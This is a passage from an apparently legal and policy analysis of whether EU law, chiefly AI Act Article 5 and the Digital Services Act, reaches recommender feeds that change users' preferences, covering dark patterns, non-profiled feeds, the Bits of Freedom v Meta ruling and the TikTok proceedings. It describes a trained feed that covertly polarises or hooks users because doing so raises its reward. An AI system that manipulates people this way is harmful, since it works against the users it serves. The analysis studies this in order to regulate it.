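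A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would raise its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's choices through the person to the reward, as it does in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it, and it is not strictly necessary, since an untrained system could in principle do something manipulative by chance.

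Intent, in their sense, doesn't require a mind. A system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They use this to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative action that a system tries once while exploring at random. If the Commission meant "incidental" in that sense, the exception would depend on how a feed came to change its users:

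- The long-horizon feed keeps choosing polarising items because conversions raise its reward, so the effect is not incidental.
- A short-horizon feed that converts people only because engineers show one random item in twenty to collect data does so incidentally, at least at first. The company could rely on the exception if it had also taken precautions.
- If a company keeps the click predictor that does best over ten items, neither predictor plans anything, but the company's selection process systematically favours the one that converts people. Paragraph 69 doesn't settle this case.

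Even the long-horizon feed does not pass every proposed test of intent. Henry Ashton's definition has four parts: the system had alternatives, it can observe when the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits from the result. The feed meets the first and last parts, because it could have shown a moderate item and it gains when a user becomes more partisan. But it observes clicks, not preferences, and a system trained by Q-learning stores only an estimate of the total reward that follows each choice. It is debatable whether storing that estimate amounts to foreseeing that a user will become more partisan. Another test is whether the system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This test is easier to apply to a feed, and it is close to the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans ran in their simulation.

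Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their scheme, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Harm means, roughly, that the person would have been better off without the system's action.

| Mark | Meaning in the paper | Role in Article 5(1)(a) |
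|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people raises the system's reward in training | Not a condition, but evidence of what a technique "objectively" aims at |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning for the effect | Related to "purposefully", which the Guidelines extend to techniques a system learned by itself |
| Covertness | People do not know how the system is trying to change them | Needed only for subliminal techniques |
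| Harm | People are worse off than they would have been | Required, and it must be significant |

The law's treatment of covertness is therefore broader than the paper's, since a technique can be manipulative even if people know about it, provided they cannot resist it. Franklin and colleagues proposed using incentive, intent and covertness together to identify purposefully manipulative techniques. They cautioned against relying too heavily on covertness, arguing that it tends to accompany manipulation but is sometimes a misleading sign of it. The law is narrower in another respect, because it requires an impaired decision, which is not one of the paper's four marks.

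The case that the long-horizon feed uses a manipulative technique looks fairly good to anyone who can see how the company trained it, but to outsiders the feed looks much like any other that shows people a lot of politics.

### Material distortion

A regulator doesn't need to find a user whose behaviour the feed has already distorted. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, which requires only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Under paragraph 84, the effects need not have fully materialised if there is "sufficient indication" that they are likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life effects. Paragraph 79 would also help the regulator. The Commission explains there that an informed decision requires understanding the options, the risks and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour, and hardly anyone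 who opens a feed understands those effects.

The Commission describes "appreciable impairment" as a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. Its explanation of the term includes interference with how people form opinions and beliefs (paragraph 78). This is the passage closest to Russell's concern, but it does not make changing someone's opinion an offence. A feed that persuades someone with good arguments changes her opinion without reducing her ability to make informed and autonomous decisions.

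The platform has a strong argument that the effects are too small for the ban to apply. In paragraph 76, the Commission asks for a substantial impact and excludes "a minor influence". In the experiments on real feeds, the average shifts in opinion and partisan feeling were small fractions of a standard deviation. An authority would struggle to call them a substantial impact on the average user.

An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations, however, could mean that everyone moved by 0.1, or that one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move at all, which would be much more serious. In paragraph 81, the Commission accepts that an authority may look at specific individuals if the average person is a poor guide, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. A feed that is different for every user is an obvious candidate for this approach.

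The authority would also have to identify the decision the feed distorted, which might be a click, another half hour of scrolling, a choice of whom to follow, or a vote. The Act requires "a decision", while the Commission writes in paragraph 77 of people who "behave in a way" or take a decision that they otherwise would not have. The Commission's broader wording would help in a case about compulsive scrolling, which may involve hardly any decisions. But a company could object that the Commission cannot broaden the Act by paraphrasing it, particularly after promising to interpret it narrowly.

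### Deciding by preferences that the feed created

Suppose the feed has converted the user in the worked example. She knows what the polarising items are, could easily choose something else and would be annoyed if the platform removed them. One condition of the ban is that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and whether she meets it depends on which recommendations the comparison leaves out. Without today's recommendation, she would probably search for a similar video herself, but without the months of recommendations that converted her, she would probably be watching something else.

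The Act does not specify which comparison to make. Recital 29's reference to accumulated harm gives some support to the longer one. But even under that comparison, the distortion must result from an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The user's ability to decide seems intact. Her preferences have changed, but the ban has no separate condition for that.

Compulsive use is easier to fit within the ban than a change in preferences. When someone wants to stop scrolling and can't, the conflict between what she does and what she says she wants is evidence that her choice is impaired. If the feed changes what she wants, that conflict shrinks, and the more complete the change, the less evidence of impairment remains.

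A regulator could place the breach before the conversion, when the user was choosing items and using the feed without knowing that it might change her politics. On the Commission's account of an informed decision, she lacked relevant information. She might well have refused to watch a polarising clip if told that it had a one-in-five chance of converting her, but at a more realistic one in a thousand she would probably have watched anyway. After a thousand such clips, however, the chance that she has converted is about 63%. Telling her the risk of a year's use might persuade her not to open the app. The decision to keep using the feed is therefore a better candidate for the distorted decision than the decision to watch any one clip.

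This argument is the most promising way to bring Russell's mechanism under Article 5(1)(a), but it could apply equally to newspapers. A newspaper subscriber doesn't know what she will think after ten years of reading the same editorials, yet nobody concludes that she could not make an informed decision to subscribe. The incentive might distinguish the two, since the long-horizon feed selects items partly because they will change the user, but an editor with a cause does that too. Another difference is that an editor's politics are usually public, whereas a user cannot discover what a trained policy is steering her towards.

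Carroll and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to define harm. Comparing a person with her original self would treat every significant change as damage, including what she learned from the news. Comparing her with the person she would have become without the recommender avoids this, but somebody must then decide whether "without" means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. She might have become more partisan under some of these too, and that would not obviously make a partisan shift acceptable.

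Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and perhaps asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Answers given beforehand seem more useful for the ban than approval given afterwards, because the change itself may lead a user to approve of it. They acknowledge that the method still requires value judgements, because a platform's interests can conflict with what its users say they want, and some of those wishes may be unethical to respect.

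### Significant harm and the causal link

Even a proven distortion is lawful under Article 5 if it does no significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and wider social harm may add to these. It judges significance by factors such as severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and whether the harm lasts. The list of harms does not include adopting more extreme opinions, and a court would be reluctant to call a lawful political opinion an injury. The Commission's Guidelines mention radicalisation, but their examples involve chatbots that push vulnerable people towards violence or self-harm.

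The number of people affected counts towards significance, but paragraph 91 of the Guidelines also requires the individual effects to be material and significant in each case. A feed that made a hundred million people very slightly angrier could do considerable damage to a country's politics without significantly harming any one of them. The passage on "systemic, indirect" effects in paragraph 93 supports the opposite view, and the Guidelines do not explain how to reconcile the two paragraphs.

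Lost time has a similar problem. Krook gives years lost to mindless scrolling as an example of significant harm that builds up. An extra 20 minutes a day for ten years comes to about 1,200 hours, or 50 full days. This is a loss if the user did not want to spend her time that way, but it isn't clearly a physical, psychological or financial harm.

The stronger case concerns health. In paragraph 90, the Commission names addictive design as a cause of compulsive behaviour, anxiety and depression, and notes that the distress can lead to insomnia and other physical problems. An authority can act once illness is reasonably likely, even if no user is ill yet.

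The causal link then becomes the main obstacle. A teenager may scroll more because she is depressed, and the feed may respond to her mood by showing her sad videos, which may or may not make her depression worse. The Commission gives depression caused by events in someone's personal life as an example of an outside factor that would not count against the company. The company would blame such events, and in many individual cases it would be right.

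The company would find it harder to ignore the feed's own contribution. One of the Commission's examples of a harmless system is a music service that infers its users' moods and recommends matching songs, while "avoiding excessive exposure to depressive songs". A video feed that detected sadness and showed more and more sad videos would lack this precaution, which presumably helps to make the music service acceptable. Under paragraph 94, an authority should consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The system's opacity may also affect the conclusion about causation, although the Commission doesn't say in whose favour.

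### Children and other vulnerable users

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the users are children, because Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age. It still requires material distortion and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 that these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions. Point (b) also does not mention a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. If a feed had changed a 13-year-old's tastes, an authority would have to show that it exploited her age to distort her behaviour and that this was likely to harm her significantly, but not that she was unable to choose freely.

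The closest example in the Guidelines is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and preferences to create personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive play. The possible results listed by the Commission include lost sleep, poor concentration, worse marks at school and social difficulties. Much of the description would fit a feed of short videos, where a child can't predict whether the next video will be wonderful or dull, and the system learns which mixture keeps that child swiping.

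In paragraph 116, the Commission describes AI systems that use addictive reward schedules to keep young users dependent on a service, and links them to anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm. It evidently had social media in mind, because the supporting footnote cites a meta-analysis of social media use and depressive symptoms among adolescents. But the study concerns an association, so it does not show that the feeds caused the symptoms.

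A platform could reply that the Commission describes the game as designed to be highly addictive, whereas the platform's engineers may only have asked for more viewing time. It could also note that the Commission distinguishes deliberately addictive features from the legitimate pursuit of engagement that respects children's autonomy and safety and does not lead to significant harm. This distinction is partly circular, because it depends on whether the engagement causes significant harm, which the authority has to assess anyway. In practice, a case about children would therefore depend mostly on evidence of harm. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach in such cases and accepts that harm tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

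The design argument is also weak because "exploitation" means objectively making use of a vulnerability, so a feed could exploit children even if no engineer planned it. In a passage about discrimination against poor people, the Commission adds that a company may be exploiting them if it knows about likely significant harm and fails to correct it. If the same reasoning applies to age, a platform whose own research showed that its feed was harming teenagers would risk breaching the ban by leaving the feed unchanged.

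Most adults get nothing from point (b) and have to rely on point (a), with its requirement of an impaired decision.

### Lawful persuasion and the Digital Services Act

A platform would try to present its feed as lawful persuasion. Paragraph 128 of the Guidelines says that a system engages in persuasion when it makes personalised recommendations "based on transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". A platform that explains its ranking and lets users adjust it would claim to fit this description. Complying with data protection and platform rules would also help, because the Commission treats compliance as a sign that a practice is probably not prohibited.

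How far this protects the long-horizon feed depends on what "transparent" means. A platform could truthfully tell users that the feed considers their viewing history and each video's popularity without telling them that it earns more when their preferences change. "User preferences" are also a doubtful defence if the recommender helped to create them. Consent would be a better defence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics, and the Commission accepts even subliminal language teaching if the user freely agrees to it with full information. Opening a video app does not imply such agreement.

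The Digital Services Act can be used to argue either way. It prohibits dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure users, and the Commission counts these as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act if they are likely to cause significant harm. The Commission does not describe recommender systems that way. Paragraph 140 of its Guidelines lists the Digital Services Act's separate duties on recommenders, then adds that Article 5 covers a broad variety of other scenarios, such as chatbots. This suggests that the Commission expected to deal with most feeds under the Digital Services Act. But the Guidelines also apply both laws to the same service, so being covered by the Digital Services Act does not exempt a feed from Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the relationship between the two laws needs further guidance.

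### Who can enforce the ban

The Commission's AI Office now decides whether to test the largest feeds against the conditions of the Article 5 ban. Its exclusive competence began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts, but none describes an ordinary social media feed. A member of the public can complain to a national authority, which can ask the AI Office to investigate.

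*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the office's new powers to carry out inspections, accept binding commitments from companies, declare that a company has broken the law, and impose fines and periodic penalties. Inspections could be particularly valuable because the best evidence for telling the long-horizon feed from a harmless one is inside the company, in its training objectives and its records of how it chose between models.

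The procedural rules were still in draft in October 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt them before the end of the year. The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A long limit is useful when the harm takes years to appear. The draft would also let companies see the evidence against them only through outside advisers.

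The Commission now supervises very large platforms under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, so it can choose the easier one. In February 2026 it announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) calls this the first enforcement action to focus on the harmful architecture of a platform. The case shows that the Commission could act on compulsive use without proving that anybody's decision was impaired. The AI Office did not yet have authority over TikTok's feed under the AI Act, so the use of the Digital Services Act does not imply that the Commission had considered Article 5 and rejected it.

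The one known attempt to use the ban against a feed is a private lawsuit. In February 2025, days after the ban began to apply, the Dutch consumer foundation SOMI announced class actions in Germany against TikTok and X. Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), a press release from SOMI's lawyers, argues that TikTok deliberately manipulates young users through addictive design and that its recommender therefore falls under the ban, but it does not go through the four conditions. SOMI wants €500 to €2,000 for each of about 20 million German users, a total of €10 billion to €40 billion.

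MLex's *X sees lawsuit over GDPR breach allegations dismissed in Germany* (2026) reports that the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the action against X on 30 April 2026 because the users' claims were not similar enough to be decided together. The reported claims concerned data protection, so the ruling gives no guidance on how to interpret Article 5. It could still weaken the case against TikTok. A personalised feed affects each user differently, and a court that requires similar claims may not accept that 20 million people suffered the same manipulation. No ruling on the TikTok claim appears to have been published.

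## The Digital Services Act's rules on explaining and switching off the feed

Three articles of the Digital Services Act apply to feeds without proof of significant harm, which is one of the hardest conditions to meet under the AI Act's ban. Article 25 bans manipulative interfaces, Article 27 requires platforms to explain how their recommenders rank content, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. None of them limits what a company's feed may maximise. They rely mainly on users to protect themselves, and the European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) says that the choice of feed helps people avoid addictive content.

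### Stating the main parameters

Under Article 27, a platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. The description must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several options, Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users switch at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears.

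This duty does not clearly cover the objective, which matters most for Russell's argument. A platform could list a user's viewing history, her likes and each video's popularity as its main parameters. These are all inputs, and a short-horizon feed and a long-horizon feed could have identical lists despite their different incentives. Article 27 does not say that the objective is the most significant criterion, though one could argue that it is, since it determines how much everything else counts. Parliament's failed amendment to the AI Act would have made the largest social media companies document the objective.

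The duty to give reasons may go further. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) reads it as suggesting that the weighting of parameters must follow some human logic, not just correlations that a machine finds. Companies that tune their weights by automated search would struggle to meet that standard. Software now adjusts even the reward on YouTube's video page, so the true reason for some settings there may be that they did best in a live test.

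*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the Act's obligations on recommenders as still largely vague. The Act requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. In separate work, Fabbri compares the signals and control options disclosed in Instagram's and TikTok's audit reports, and the signals are again inputs. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they quote no findings about what any of the feeds maximises. They also point out that the law does not define "most significant", so platforms and auditors interpret it themselves.

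Users may learn little even when a platform discloses an input. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) predicts that a platform using data about people's emotions would be unlikely to specify which emotion it had recognised. A user might then learn that her mood affects her feed, but not that the feed shows her sadder videos when she is sad. Explanations of individual recommendations can also be false. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with "You commented on similar videos".

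### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data, such as viewing history, to predict things about a person. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this option as, roughly, a version that is not personalised. Some platforms meet the requirement with a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows.

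A feed without a profile could not manipulate people in the way Kasirzadeh and Evans found in their simulation, because the simulated feed had to learn which way a user leaned before it could push her further.

But Article 38 restricts only the information about users that a feed can draw on, not what the feed maximises. In the worked example, the feed that always shows polarising items uses no information about the user, yet gets more clicks over ten items than the moderate one. A platform could offer that feed to everybody as its non-profiled option, though it would probably do less well with a varied audience because the same posts would drive some people away. A chronological feed removes the problem more thoroughly, since no trained model chooses the order. It can still reflect earlier recommendations through the accounts people followed while using the algorithm, as happened in the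 experiment on X.

The audits show how hard it is to check whether a non-profiled option works. According to Solarova and colleagues, auditors can confirm that another mode exists, but not whether it stops profiling or just uses less data and targets people in another way. TikTok's auditors admitted they could not establish whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period, and they gave a negative conclusion. The other platforms' auditors gave positive conclusions despite similar difficulties.

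The Brussels-based digital rights group EDRi submitted its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) to the Belgian regulator in March. EDRi says that YouTube users can get recommendations without profiling only by switching off their history, the feature that lets them find videos they have already watched. It also says that the account setup screens never mention the non-profiled option. These are a complainant's allegations, but a regulator could easily check them.

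### Manipulative interfaces

Article 25 bans platforms from designing, organising or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their freedom to make informed decisions. Recital 67 calls such practices "dark patterns" and covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect". The wording resembles the AI Act's, but Article 25 requires neither an AI system nor significant harm.

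Article 25 less clearly covers the ranking itself. A regulator could argue that the order of posts is part of how a platform organises its interface. But the recital refers to an interface's structure, design and functionalities, and its examples concern how platforms present choices, such as making one button more prominent than another. A feed that gradually changes what someone wants does not fit those examples well.

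Another difficulty is that Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices or the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The directive could be read as covering every commercial practice aimed at consumers, fair or unfair, in which case Article 25 would hardly ever protect an ordinary person using Instagram. It could also be read as covering only the practices it prohibits, so that Article 25 can apply to the rest. The second reading makes more sense for a law meant to protect consumers, but the directive prohibits so much that little may be left for Article 25.

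The Commission nevertheless fined X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches of the Act. One concerned the blue checkmark, which still suggested that X had verified an account's owner even though anybody could buy one. The decision did not discuss the overlap with the 2005 directive.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The most detailed ruling on these articles came from a Dutch court. Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds, but returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, using an urgent procedure because Dutch parliamentary elections were approaching.

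On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed when they changed sections or closed and reopened the app. Meta also had to make the option directly and easily accessible to them in several places where it was not, including Facebook's home page and the short-video sections of both platforms. It had two weeks to make the changes and would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

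The court reasoned that users who select a chronological feed have probably thought about it, and that they do not decide to undo that choice by tapping through to another section. A user who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice about 3,650 times a year. The court thought this would lead to "choice fatigue" and considered the resetting a dark pattern that seriously interfered with users' autonomy. It also linked the choice of feed to the freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. Because the order to preserve the choice rests on Article 27(3) as well as Article 25, it does not depend on how courts read the exclusion in Article 25(2).

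Meta's auditors, by contrast, had found the control directly and easily accessible on both platforms in their report covering August 2023 to June 2024. The interfaces may have changed since then, but the disagreement suggests that an auditor's approval is weak evidence that people can find the control.

The court did not rule on the complaint that the chronological version lacked some functions. For example, users had to return to the profiled version to read their direct messages. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains that there was no ruling on this because Bits of Freedom had not asked for a specific remedy.

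Meta had told the district court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. On appeal, it argued that they affected the core of its systems and needed approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) gave it until 31 December and noted that the duty to respect users' choices also applies outside elections. Meta reported making the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March.

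Before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Digital Services Act, saying it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties when it upheld the orders on 10 March. It doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom argued that a small arrow beside Instagram's "For You" label was too obscure, but the court disagreed because people generally recognise the symbol as a menu.

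Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the Act. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court and that it believes the matter belongs to the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. So far, the interpretation that a user's choice must persist rests on one preliminary ruling by a lower court, and Meta has had to apply it only in the Netherlands.

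### How many people switch

Neither the platforms nor the Commission appears to have published figures on how many users choose a non-profiled feed. In August 2025, two years after the first very large platforms had to offer the option, the Commission invited bids for research that would, among other things, show how often people choose it.

When the experiment on X began, about a quarter of its participants were already using the chronological feed. This figure is only a rough guide, because the participants were Americans who had agreed to take part in a paid study, and X's chronological feed was probably easier to find than Facebook's or YouTube's.

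A low figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because people might not know about the option, might have grown tired of selecting it, or might like the profiled feed. The survey of Twitter users slightly supports the last explanation, though not for political posts.

The Dutch ruling makes it possible to distinguish between some of these explanations. Since January 2026, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have been able to choose a feed and have that choice persist, while users in neighbouring countries have not. If use of the chronological feed rose sharply in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the old design had probably been suppressing it. If Dutch use barely changed, most people either don't want a chronological feed or still don't know they can have one. Meta must already have the data needed to make this comparison.

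### Whether informed users can protect themselves

A feed that changes users' preferences can affect their choice between feeds even if they understand both perfectly and can switch with one tap. In the worked example, a user clicks on half of moderate items and 40% of polarising ones, until the feed converts her and she clicks on 80% of polarising ones. Suppose her chronological feed contains equal numbers of each, and her clicks reflect what she wants. Before the conversion, she would click on 45% of the chronological feed and 40% of an all-polarising one, so she would choose the chronological feed. Afterwards, she would click on 65% and 80% respectively, so she would choose the feed that changed her.

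The best time to offer the choice is therefore before the feed has had much influence, such as when someone opens an account. If EDRi is right, YouTube does not mention the choice at that point. The Amsterdam ruling lets an early choice remain in force, whereas under the old design the profiled feed could influence users again each time they reopened the app.

The switch works better for people whose behaviour has changed but whose wishes have not. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it has a reason to turn profiling off. So does someone who keeps clicking on angry political posts but would rather not see them. Complete conversion, as in the example, is the extreme case. The experiments on real feeds mostly found small shifts in opinion, which suggests that many users could still choose much as they would have before.

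Defenders of the switch can also reply that it protects autonomy without requiring the state to judge anybody's preferences. To override the converted user who keeps the profiled feed, a regulator would have to decide that her new interest in politics was not really hers. The switch leaves the decision to her, and she can change her mind at any time. It also helps people who dislike profiling for other reasons, whether or not feeds change preferences.

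This is a strong argument for having the option, but a weaker one for relying on it alone, because the alternatives are so limited. Article 38 requires only one non-profiled feed, so a user has no right to personal recommendations from a system that gains nothing by changing her. The chronological feed may also have drawbacks. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. And when one person leaves the profiled feed, that does not change what politicians and influencers write to succeed in everyone else's.

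Before the 2024 European elections, campaigners wanted the Commission to have profiling turned off by default, according to The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*. The state would not have to judge preferences, since anyone who wanted a profiled feed could turn it on. New users would decide before the feed had influenced them, but years of profiled recommendations may already have helped form existing users' preferences.

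## The risk duties and the cases against TikTok and Meta

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require each very large online platform to look for the risks that its own service creates and reduce them, whereas explanations and alternative feeds leave users to protect themselves. The Commission has relied on these articles against a TikTok scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and against the addictive design of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. In November 2026 it used them against the way TikTok's "For You" feed responds to its users. The November case comes closest to Russell's argument, although the Commission describes a slightly different process from the one he had in mind.

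### Assessing risks and reducing them

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this every year, and also before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists four groups of risk:

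- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for physical and mental well-being

The article then names the factors a company must examine, starting with the design of its recommender systems (Prighter, *Article 34*). The company must assess whether its ranking makes any of the listed risks worse, even if every post is lawful. CMPF, a media research centre in Florence, points out that the Act's recitals cover harmful but legal content and include a warning that advertising-driven design can amplify social harms.

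Preference change is not on the list, so a regulator would have to connect it to a risk that is. If a feed made its users more partisan, the obvious choice would be civic discourse. The Act covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse, whereas consequences for well-being must be serious. The regulator could also rely on fundamental rights. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), from the University of Luxembourg, lists distorted user autonomy among the possible effects of a platform's design choices. The Commission's cases on addictive design and rabbit holes rest mainly on well-being and the protection of minors, so it does not have to judge anyone's political views.

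Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risks the company has found. The Act's suggestions include redesigning interfaces and testing and adapting recommender systems (PPC Land, *Systemic risk*). Companies must also consider how a measure affects fundamental rights, since a platform could reduce almost any risk by deleting a great deal of lawful speech. Effectiveness is probably the most demanding of the four conditions. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) treats a measure against rabbit holes as effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that do harm through repetition. Offering many tools that hardly anyone uses would not meet that standard.

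A company can break one of these articles without breaking the other. A platform with a harmless feed but a careless risk report would breach Article 34, and the Commission could show this largely from the company's own documents. A case under Article 35 also needs evidence that the safeguards don't work well enough. Neither article requires proof that the feed impaired anyone's decision or harmed a particular user, so both are much easier to apply to a feed than the Article 5 ban.

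### What platforms owe to children

Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use, not only the very large ones, to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission adopted guidelines on these measures on 14 July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it enforces Article 28, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission.

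The minors guidelines advise platforms to prioritize children's explicit signals over implicit ones when recommending content. If a girl presses "not interested" on dieting videos, she should get fewer of them, even if she watches every one to the end. Pressing the button is better evidence of what she wants than viewing time, which cannot show whether she enjoyed a video or found it hard to look away.

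In its July 2026 report, the Board names recommenders designed to maximise engagement as a risk factor for compulsive use and for amplifying content that may harm children's mental health. It also lists measures that companies have taken, such as turning off autoplay by default for minors. But the Board declines to call any of them good practice and states that nothing in the report is guidance on Articles 34 and 35. The report therefore gives companies little information about how much engagement ranking those two articles allow.

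### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission begins by opening formal proceedings to investigate a possible breach. It can then demand documents and data, interview people and inspect premises. If it comes to think the company has broken the Act, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company may examine the evidence and reply in writing. The Commission can then adopt a decision, which may include a fine, or accept commitments from the company and make them binding.

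The Act sets no deadline for any of this. The Commission fined X in December 2025, 17 months after issuing its preliminary findings. As Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out, the Commission can order interim measures during a case if users are at risk of serious damage. It has not done so in TikTok's case.

The main proceedings against TikTok opened on 19 February 2024. According to IT-Online, they cover addictive design, rabbit holes, the protection of minors, researchers' access to public data and advertising transparency. TikTok settled the advertising transparency issue through binding commitments in December 2025.

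### Paying people to watch

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The Commission opened separate proceedings the same month. It suspected that, before launch, TikTok had not assessed the programme's risks, in particular its addictive effect, or taken effective measures to reduce them.

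TikTok suspended the programme within days and then committed to withdrawing it permanently from the EU. The Commission made the commitment binding in August 2024, which closed the case.

The Commission could move quickly because the Act requires an assessment before a risky launch, so it didn't have to wait until users became addicted. TikTok could also easily withdraw the programme, since the ordinary app didn't depend on it. TikTok has fought the later cases, which concern core features of the service.

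### Addictive design on TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced the risks of its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission said these features could shift people's brains into "autopilot mode" and encourage compulsive use by continually "rewarding" users with new videos. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

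TikTok offered screen-time limits and parental controls, but the Commission found the limits easy to dismiss and thought the controls demanded too much time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the service, including by disabling key addictive features, adding effective screen-time breaks and "adapting its recommender system", according to the German broadcaster DW. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. By early November the Commission had not adopted a final decision.

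Internal documents from American lawsuits suggest why the screen-time tools achieved so little. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compare these documents with TikTok's EU risk reports. TikTok's leadership would accept at most a 5% drop in viewing time from the tools among groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5% drop for someone at that threshold would be about 12 minutes. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools reduced minors' use in tests by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

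These documents come mostly from the plaintiffs' side, some are several years old, and part of the data covers only American users. The 5% limit is still revealing because a very effective tool would have failed TikTok's own test. The company would have kept the weaker version even if nobody wanted children to scroll all night. The same thing happens when a company compares click predictors by how many clicks each gets over ten items and keeps the one that converts users.

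Slaughter and May's *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, makes the best case against the February findings. The Act doesn't define addictive design or expressly prohibit it, and mentions addiction only in its recitals. The Commission's own 2024 review of consumer law found that no specific EU provision dealt with addictive features, which left legal uncertainty. A company therefore can't tell when high engagement becomes unlawful addiction. The firm also asks whether the Commission can show that particular features cause harm rather than just accompany it, and whether a less drastic remedy than a redesign would be enough. Competitors that kept the same features could win TikTok's users.

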